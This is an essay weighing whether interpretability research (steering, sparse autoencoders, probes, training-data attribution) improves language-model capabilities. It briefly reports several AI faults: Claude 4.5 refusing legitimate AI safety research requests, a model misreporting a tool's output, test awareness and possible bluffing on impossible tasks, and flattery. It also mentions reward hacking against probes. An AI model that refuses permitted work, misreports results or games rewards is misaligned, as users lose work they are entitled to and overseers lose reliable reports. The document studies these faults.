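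Lee and colleagues did not test a large language model, and there is reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to one. Grokking requires a network to see the same examples many times and memorise them long before it generalises. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it before generalising. Individual skills might still go through a similar delay, but Lee and colleagues' results don't show whether they do.

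Grokfast also draws little on Nanda's analysis. Lee and colleagues cite it as background, including the idea that general patterns form slowly, but their method comes from signal processing and resembles *momentum*, a standard way of smoothing gradients. They didn't need to know that the network was adding angles. *NeuralGrok* (2025) relies even less on such knowledge. It trains a small second network to transform the gradients, adjusting it according to how well the main model then does on a separate part of the training data.

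### Training data that promotes induction heads

Induction heads offer a better test for language models, because they form quite suddenly during ordinary pretraining and researchers know what they do. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size. Their formation also depends heavily on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the data and how reliably the second token follows the first. A developer might therefore get induction heads sooner by choosing suitable training text.

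Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for that text. For each training text *z*, they estimated its influence on an induction head:

influence(*z*) = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*f*

*L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the text, *f* is a score for how well the head does its job, and **H** describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The terms involving *L* and **H** estimate how the head's weights would shift if the text counted for more in training, and ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in the score. An ordinary influence calculation uses the loss on some test text in place of *f* and covers the whole model.

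The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, database records and strings of repeated nonsense. Chen and colleagues then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential texts, at most a tenth of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating those texts made them form earlier. Removing or repeating random texts had no such effect. The models' in-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which supports Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis for small models.

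Chen and colleagues also made artificial data by giving the 2,000 texts that most influenced the smallest model to a large language model, which described their patterns and wrote programs to generate similar texts. Adding this data raised induction scores by 10–16% at the end of the training window they studied. In the 160-million-parameter model, data based on the 14-million-parameter model's influential texts improved scores by 10%, compared with 3% for data based on the larger model's own influential texts, so a developer could save compute by doing the analysis on a small model.

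But the advantage was temporary. In the experiments that repeated or removed real texts, the head scores eventually converged to similar levels. The artificial data barely changed the models' loss on ordinary text or their recall of facts. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their method does no harm, but it also shows no general benefit. They suggest that such data could make pretraining more efficient, but these results don't yet support that. They traced influential texts in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but retraining models that large was too expensive.

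Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the stricter comparison, using the same compute for every version of a model. They mixed short copying exercises into the Pile, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The chance of an exercise appearing before each ordinary text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end. The table compares models trained with and without the exercises. The last two columns give the fall in accuracy on short pattern-matching tasks, such as capitalising a word, when the researchers disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer.

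| Parameters | Perplexity, text only | Perplexity, with exercises | Fall in accuracy, text only | Fall in accuracy, with exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The exercises made every model worse at predicting ordinary text. The harm was greatest in the smallest model, which trained on only 2.6 billion tokens and so had the most to gain from a head start. Scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. On the pattern-matching tasks, where induction heads should help most, the billion-parameter model did clearly better without the exercises.

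The last two columns may explain why. The exercises increased copying activity in the two smaller models and moved it into earlier layers, but the models relied on it less. Sabry and Belz think the exercises may have created several interchangeable copying heads, whereas ordinary text led the model to depend on a few. They caution that part of the harm may come from giving the model less real text. Random tokens are also a crude way to teach copying, and richer exercises might do better. But a developer with a fixed budget would have to give up real text to make room for the exercises, and this version of them doesn't make up for that loss.

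### Three attempts under the five tests

| Test | Superposition and scaling | Grokfast | Data for induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Builds openly on Anthropic's toy model | Cites Nanda's analysis as background | Starts from Olsson and colleagues |
| Design | Proposes a direction but no new model | Comes from signal processing | The data copies what the heads do |
| Gain | Untested | Large, on networks that grok | None in general performance |
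| Scale | The theory roughly fits models of up to 70 billion parameters | No large language model | Training runs of up to 1 billion parameters |
| Counterfactual | nGPT existed before the theory | Didn't need the analysis | No advance to explain |

The data experiments are the best designed, and their results can be most clearly credited to interpretability, but they either left general performance unchanged or reduced it. This matters when reading surveys of interpretability applications. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gather more than 200 papers on using mechanistic interpretability to improve models, and list efficient training among the uses. They argue that scaling is running into bottlenecks and that further progress must come from understanding models' internal mechanisms. A long list of attempts can show that researchers want such progress, but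 each attempt still has to beat ordinary training at equal compute.

These findings have helped less than the work on attention, perhaps because ordinary transformers already learn induction early in training and seem to arrive at superposition by themselves. A method that only speeds up either therefore has little left to improve. State-space models, by contrast, lacked a skill that the study of induction heads helped their designers identify.

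Liu and colleagues' suggestion is the exception, because it would take models beyond what ordinary training does. It would also undermine Olah's hope that capabilities and understanding would advance together, because a developer who used this idea from interpretability to pack a model's features more tightly would make the model more efficient but harder to interpret.

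## Steering models with their internal features

Steering changes how strongly a feature is active while a trained model runs, without changing the model's weights. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues present steering as a way to improve alignment, capability and efficiency. If turning up one feature made a model better at mathematics, a tool built for safety research would also be a way to raise capabilities without retraining.

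### How steering works

To steer a model, researchers choose a layer and a direction *v*, and add a multiple of that direction to the residual stream at each token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. If *v* has length 1, the stream's component along *v* (the dot product *h* · *v*) rises by α. A negative α lowers it. The later layers then take the altered stream as input.

Researchers can find *v* in several ways. A sparse autoencoder provides one direction for each of its features, without labelled examples. The *difference-in-means* method averages the model's activity over texts that contain a concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Researchers can also train *v* directly, adjusting it until the model's outputs improve on some measure.

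Steering one feature also shifts others, because features overlap. Adding direction *v* at strength α changes the reading of a feature with direction *w* by α(*v* · *w*). In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.03, so a strength of 100 moves thousands of unrelated features at once, each by about 3 units up or down. This is one likely reason strong steering damages models.

The best-known demonstration is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature that was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, and they amplified it. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

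Anthropic described this as a precise change to the model's internal activity, unlike prompting the model to pretend or fine-tuning it to produce "a new black box". The demonstration showed that the feature affected behaviour in a direction its label would suggest. The change also made the model a worse assistant, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

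Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects on the same model more carefully. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, out of millions, and tried strengths from −20 to 20 on a scale of their own. They ran three kinds of test on the steered models:

- MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, for general ability
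- BBQ, a test of nine kinds of social bias
- multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, for political opinions

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers about bias and politics with little effect on its general ability. Anthropic called this range the "sweet spot" and was surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

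Within the sweet spot, steering some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age-bias score by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

Other effects were harder to predict. A feature active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10%, but also raised the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic's researchers had labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and they concluded that these labels don't reliably predict the effects of turning the features up.

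Anthropic did not claim that any feature improved general ability, and it had not chosen features that seemed likely to. For the 29 it tested, the best outcome on MMLU was no noticeable loss. Another team tried to steer Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to refuse harmful requests more often. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the model also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any of the questions on those tests, so refusals can't explain the lower scores.

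### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to talk about bridges can prompt it to do so instead of steering its internal features. Anthropic's early comparison found that prompts had about the same intended and unintended effects as steering, though it covered only a few political questions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a much larger scale. Its co-authors include Potts, who defends interpretability's record of improving models.

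They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, and used several methods to make the models work each concept into their replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a fluent paragraph about baseball scores zero overall if the user asked for a recipe and the reply doesn't include one. The table averages the results over the two layers in each model.

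| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of internal activity) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting beat the sparse autoencoders by a wide margin, and by more in the larger model. This makes sense, because a larger model follows instructions better but doesn't improve a poorly chosen direction. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed, needed labelled examples of each concept, so it lacked the main advantage of sparse autoencoders.

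Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor scores were partly due to their automatic descriptions of the features, which tend to pick out particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with the tags that users had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag for each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering the larger Gemma model came close to the LoRA score from AxBench for several sites.

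This is a real improvement, but the test was also easier. AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested each method on producing all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that the sparse autoencoder represented best. Scores for prompting also rose, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the automatic descriptions, and prompting stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison may be unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. That matters to a scientist checking whether a feature has the right label, but a company choosing a method has no reason to ignore that training. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in products.

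### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) used steering both during and after training to control character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, the researchers prompted a model to show it and then to avoid it, and took the difference between the model's average activity in the two sets of replies. They tested these vectors on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

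Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model an unwanted trait. Subtracting the trait's vector from the finished model reduced the trait but also lowered the model's MMLU score. The researchers therefore added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method Anthropic compared to a vaccine. For example, if the training data would normally raise the model's reading for flattery by 6 units, and steering already supplies those 6 units, training does not push the weights in that direction, and the reading returns to normal once the vector is removed.

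Steering during training limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. That makes it more practical than steering afterwards, but it preserves ability rather than adding to it. It could still help capabilities indirectly by letting a developer use training data that teaches a valuable skill but also encourages flattery. The experiments didn't test this.

### Features that trigger step-by-step working

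A gain in ability is more likely to show up in mathematics. Language models solve many more problems when they write out their working, so developers often use *chain-of-thought* prompts, which ask the model to think step by step. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that would have the same effect without such a prompt.

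The researchers gave each model 1,000 mathematics problems, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. They compared how active the sparse autoencoder's features were at the first step of the answer under each prompt, then steered with each of the features that differed most to see which ones helped. In the final tests, they added the chosen feature only at the first step and let the model continue normally. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the average answer length in tokens.

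| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |

Changing one feature at one step tripled a model's accuracy, but the starting accuracy was low because the prompt discouraged the model from showing its working. Steering made the answers longer, which shows that it reversed this handicap. Steering did worse than the chain-of-thought prompt, which any user can type, in five of the six models that He and colleagues tested.

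The shorter answers from steering might count as an efficiency gain. In the largest model, steering used about a fifth as many tokens as the chain-of-thought prompt, but accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. Whether this is useful depends on how it compares with a prompt that asks for two or three lines of working. Adding steering to the chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by about 5 points in two of the smaller models, and by less than 2 points or not at all in the other four.

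Steering may also help by changing the first few words of an answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) found that a difference-in-means vector raised a Gemma model's GSM8K accuracy by making the model consistently begin its answers with "First". Adding that word by hand worked about as well. Steering with a single well-chosen feature usually did better than the vector, but a prompt with eight worked examples did much better than both.

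*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which steering did not improve accuracy on harder problems. The researchers amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B. One feature left accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, unchanged at 26.7%, and the other two lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. All three lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and one of them cut it from 37.9% to 13.6%. The experiment used one fixed steering strength, so careful tuning might have avoided some of the harm.

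### Steering base models toward reasoning models

The best case for a capabilities gain comes from work on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning, check them and go back when something fails. A reasoning model usually starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, including Nanda, tested how much of a reasoning model's improvement over its base model they could reproduce by steering the base model without changing its weights.

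They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activity, averaged over each sentence. It sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. The two models then solved a problem together:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the software writes that token.
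2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder identifies which kind of step the reasoning model's activity corresponds to.
3. The software adds the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activity, and the base model chooses the token.

The share of the gap recovered is

(steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score).

Four of the nine reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Four others were *distilled*, meaning that they were trained to imitate solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The last, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

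| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distilled | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
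| R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models and 11% for the other five, including QwQ-32B. The 76% average somewhat overstates the result because it gives small models with small gaps the same weight as larger models. ORZ-0.5B, for example, had improved on its base model by only 9 points on MATH500. For the two larger RL-trained models, steering recovered about half of the gap on competition problems.

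Venhoff and colleagues ran good checks on whether the vectors matter. With the RL-trained models, they steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. When they picked the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they checked. When they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, the base model did worse than with no steering. The vectors therefore have a more specific effect than just disrupting the model's usual behavior.

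However, the method needs a finished reasoning model to run alongside the base model and decide when to steer and which vector to use. The pair takes more compute than the reasoning model alone and gives worse answers in nearly every test, so the method isn't a practical way to build a better model. A developer could try to train a small classifier to make the same decisions with less compute, but Venhoff and colleagues didn't test one.

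### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, removed the need for a second model. They added one vector per layer and used RL to train only those vectors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, this means training about 131,000 parameters.

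Training the vectors on GSM8K raised the chat version of that model from 66.0% to 87.2% on the test problems, the same as training all the weights. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full training. In several comparisons on competition problems, the vectors did better than full training, perhaps because training so few numbers makes overfitting less likely.

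The jump from 0.6% exaggerates what the vectors achieved. A model got credit only for a correct answer inside a special marker, which a base model has not been trained to use. Venhoff and colleagues, with different prompts and grading, measured 51.9% on GSM8K for a Qwen base model of the same generation and size. Much of the gain probably came from the model learning to present its answer in the marker. The chat model's improvement of 21 points is more convincing because it started from a reasonable score.

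A second paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined how such vectors work. The last-layer vector acts mainly on the first token of the answer and makes openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the second-to-last layer does the same for words that describe a process and symbols that structure the answer. Vectors trained on one model also worked in other models from the same family.

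These vectors take little storage, and a developer could switch them on for mathematics and off for other tasks. LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, already offers both advantages, and it scored higher than the vectors in 13 of the 16 comparisons in the first paper. The vectors also reduce the work of training by less than the number of trained values suggests, because the model still has to write and grade many practice solutions.

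### Adding ability or selecting it

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it has. Giving the model many attempts helps distinguish the two. Suppose a base model solves a problem 5% of the time. With 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). If training raises its first-attempt success rate to 80%, the training has made the model use an ability it already had. If the base model would fail a million times and the trained model succeeds, the training has added a new ability.

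*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities or selects among those it already has. One influential result supporting selection is that RL-trained models do better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models catch up when both get many attempts. Other researchers, however, have found solutions from RL-trained models that never appeared in the base model's attempts. Hu and colleagues describe one way both findings could be true, which is that RL can extend a model's abilities only if earlier training has taught it the separate skills that a solution combines.

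Venhoff and colleagues mostly favor selection. They conclude that RL teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has, while distillation teaches it new kinds. The high recovery for RL-trained models supports the first claim. The second rests on a failure to find good vectors, which they acknowledge might reflect the limits of the method.

Other evidence complicates the second half. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used a distilled model's solutions to derive a vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of working and tries another. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, base models already have a direction for backtracking, and later training puts it to use. Both findings could be true if a base model has some of the parts of a skill but can't yet use them together.

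Sinii and colleagues' argument for selection has a gap. They infer that the base model already had the skills because a vector was enough to bring them out, but this assumes that a vector can only amplify what a model already represents. That is reasonable, since 131,000 numbers could hardly contain a method for solving equations that the model had never learned. But they could contain a good deal about the format and opening words that earn a reward, and part of the vectors' effect did turn out to come from these.

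Selection still matters for capabilities. A company can't sell a model that solves a customer's problem once in 20 attempts unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Under the definition used here, a finding that made models reliable in this way would be a capabilities insight, even if it added no abilities that the base model lacked. The maximum gain would be smaller than from adding new abilities, because steering can't select a solution that the model can't produce.

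Choosing which behaviours to steer a model toward is also hard. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that the behaviours training amplifies are not the ones that best predict a correct answer, so steering a model toward what reasoning models visibly do more often, such as checking their work, may not make it more accurate. Reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on some tasks because they recovered from mistakes two to three times as often, and on others because they made fewer mistakes. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the chat models did better.

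### What developers gain from steering

Steering passes the tests of credit and design more easily than most of the earlier cases, since interpretability researchers did much of the work. He et al. and Venhoff et al. both used sparse autoencoders to choose what to steer. The RL-trained vectors are a weaker example because training them is closer to fine-tuning only a model's bias terms, and Sinii et al. used interpretability mainly to explain the result.

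Steering does badly on the gain test. In almost every comparison, developers already had a chain-of-thought prompt, LoRA or the reasoning model itself, which worked as well or better. Scale is less of a problem because the experiments covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, although steering recovered less of the gap on competition problems in the larger RL-trained models.

The counterfactual case is also weak, because OpenAI and DeepSeek had built reasoning models by RL before these experiments began, and Venhoff and colleagues needed such a model to find their vectors. Their conclusion, which they suggest has implications for developing reasoning models efficiently, may be more useful than their method. A developer who believed that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has might spend less on RL and more on giving the base model a wider range of skills. But the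 usual recipe already combines imitation of worked solutions with RL, and developers arrived at it by seeing what worked.

It is unclear whether better control is itself a capability. Customers will pay more for a model that keeps to a role or stops flattering them, and Anthropic classifies training for helpfulness under "alignment capabilities". But if anything that makes a product more useful counted as a capability, almost every safety improvement would be a capabilities gain, and the distinction would no longer help anyone decide what to publish.

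A better rule is to count control as a capability gain only when it lets a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, or complete them with fewer resources. A bank's chatbot that never strays from mortgages is more useful to the bank, but it can't answer harder questions than before. A coding assistant that keeps to its instructions for 200 steps instead of 50 can finish jobs it previously couldn't. Persona vectors and steering toward a concept don't yet qualify. In AxBench, increasing the strength of each steering method made the model worse at following the user's instruction, which is the skill the coding assistant needs most.

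## Using interpretability to train and repair models

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged. Developers can make more lasting changes by using interpretability while training a model, either to find the cause of a fault or to reward the model based on a probe's readings of its activations. They need only a tool that gives accurate readings of that model, not a new idea about how networks work in general.

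### Faults that Anthropic traced in Claude Opus 4.6

The most detailed public examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, whose internal activity Anthropic examined before releasing it. Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), a report on its testing, describes early versions that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

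The researchers investigated with a tool that describes a model's activity in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they built it from two copies of the model. The first copy receives the residual stream *h* at one token and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and produces *ĥ*, its reconstruction of *h*. Training brings the reconstruction closer to the original, and the researchers measure success by

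1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where E is an average over many tokens and *h̄* is the average activity. The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 if it recovers *h* exactly. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score highly and still be false. The tool tended to get the theme right but could invent details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave more weight to claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens and checked their conclusions with other methods. In one check, they replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme. They then converted the edit into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

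For the vodka prompt, the descriptions mentioned Russian from the word "next" onwards, well before "vodka". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The model seemed to represent the user as a Russian speaker writing in broken English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with the untranslated reply. According to The Decoder's press report *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they guessed that such examples existed and later confirmed it.

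This is probably the clearest published case in which analysing a production model's internals led to a defect in its training data. The system card describes the switching as a problem of earlier versions, which suggests that Anthropic corrected the data, but it doesn't describe a correction or compare how often the switching occurred before and after. A correction would help customers, because a reply in a language they can't read is useless to them, but it would not enable the model to solve harder problems.

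Anthropic might also have found the fault without the tool, by searching for training examples whose prompt and reply were in different languages. But someone would have had to think of that search, and it would also have returned many legitimate translation exercises. The descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look specifically for translated prompts.

### Diagnosis without a measured repair

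Other parts of the audit explained a fault but did not report a fix. In one test, researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model intended to mislead the user.

They traced which features had influenced the answer and found a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it attended more to that result than to the tool's output. The deception features became active after the model had written 491, which suggests that it represented the report as misleading only after making it. A developer who knew this might train the model to copy tool results more faithfully. That would make the model more honest and more useful for debugging, since a programmer needs to know when a tool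 returns the wrong number.

Anthropic's monitoring of training tasks could affect a model's abilities more directly. Its researchers tracked features that represent awareness of being tested. One class of these features was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from impossible tasks, such as querying an empty database or proving a false theorem. Removing such tasks would save training compute and might stop a model from learning to bluff. But the model usually wrote that it suspected a test, so a text search might have found many of the same tasks.

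The tool was more informative about a problem that had stopped showing in the model's replies. When asked about animal welfare in a particular format, Claude Opus 4 had sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in one of Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic attributed this to training on published transcripts of the experiment, a connection it could make without looking inside the model because the replies named the company. An early version of Opus 4.6 had the same fault, which became much rarer in the final version without any targeted fix. But even when the final model replied normally, the tool's descriptions of its activity still mentioned Jones Foods. This is useful to a safety auditor, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

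Interpretability probably contributed little to the largest measured improvement in this part of the card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had told Anthropic that Claude 4.5 models refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic cut the refusal rate on a set of reasonable requests from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. Its reported internal analysis was of Opus 4.6 itself. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model read a harmless one, which explains the remaining refusals rather than the improvement.

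Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how well the tool helps AI agents find the cause of a fault, using a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. The Decoder reports that agents with the tool but not the training data identified the cause in 12% of runs, while agents that could only question the model or use sparse autoencoders almost never did. A company investigating its own model could also search the training data, but 12% is still low.

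Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, thinks such tools could have helped OpenAI with the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was "off". Better tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a specific cause. This is plausible, though nobody tested it at the time.

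Fault-finding does well on two of the five tests, credit and scale, because Anthropic's researchers credit their tools with the diagnoses and used those tools on a model the company sells. The language-switching case also does well on design, since the researchers learned from the analysis what to look for in the data. Fault-finding falls short on gain, because none of these diagnoses comes with a measured improvement in general ability, and the repairs they suggest would mostly make the model more reliable. On the counterfactual test, the cases range from Jones Foods, where the cause was clear from the reply, to the tool-result case, where outsiders reading the same transcript could easily have mistaken an error for a lie.

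### From a probe's reading to a training signal

A developer who can measure a property inside a model can also train on that measurement. A simple probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the model's activity, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. To detect false claims, for example, researchers collect claims with known labels and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* matches the labels as closely as possible. The probe is *well calibrated* if about 70% of the claims that it scores at 0.7 are in fact false.

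The developer could use *p* to filter data by scoring every text in a training set and discarding those above a threshold. Filtering doesn't change the texts themselves, so it does little to make the probe less reliable. Using *p* as a reward is riskier. The model writes several answers, the probe scores each one, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the better scores, including anything that exploits the probe's mistakes.

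Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so probe rewards are attractive for tasks where it can't. To check a long factual essay, for example, a developer has to pay people or use a large model with web search. Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning models cites research in which linear probes could read from particular layers whether an answer was correct, but it lists applied interpretability among the underexplored challenges. A reward based on such a probe would add little in school mathematics, where answers are already easy to check, but could add more in law or history.

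Zhang and colleagues are more confident about such applications, and list reasoning and multilingual ability among the eight practical uses in their survey. One experiment, which reports its costs and results in detail, gives the clearest evidence of how useful a probe can be as a reward.

### Goodfire's rewards for factual accuracy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, so this is a company's own result. They trained the 12-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, on about 20,000 questions in subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, supplied the labels for the probes and used web search to check the claims.

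The method works as follows:

1. One probe picks out each factual claim in the model's answer, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If the estimate is high, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate conversation. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the reply, and a further probe uses that copy's activity to estimate whether the reply resolved the error. Retractions and corrections have separate probes.
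4. The original model also scores the reply for legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of these two scores and the probe's score.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder to earn a high reward with nonsense that happens to score well on the probe. Suppose all three scores run from 0 to 1. A clear, relevant correction with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7 earns 0.63. A garbled one with a probe score of 0.95 but a legibility score of 0.2 earns at most 0.19.

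Prasad and colleagues reported that, after 360 training steps, their full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points of the reduction. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The other 13 came from hallucinations that the retractions and corrections resolved directly. For each suspect claim, the system also generated 32 candidate retractions or corrections and used the probes to choose the best.

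An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted replies achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. Probes can therefore produce about half of the headline reduction without being used as rewards. The average number of claims per answer also fell from 63.6 to 59.1 when the system inserted replies. If most of the missing claims would have been false, part of the reduction came from making fewer claims.

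On answers with inserted replies, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes flagged only 56% of the false claims. The model then corrected 22% of the errors they caught, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Corrections make the model more capable because they give the user the right date or name, while retractions only make it more honest.

The method's greatest strength seems to be its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. The lower figure doesn't include the cost of having Gemini label the examples used to train the probes. But once a developer has the probes, each extra training step costs little.

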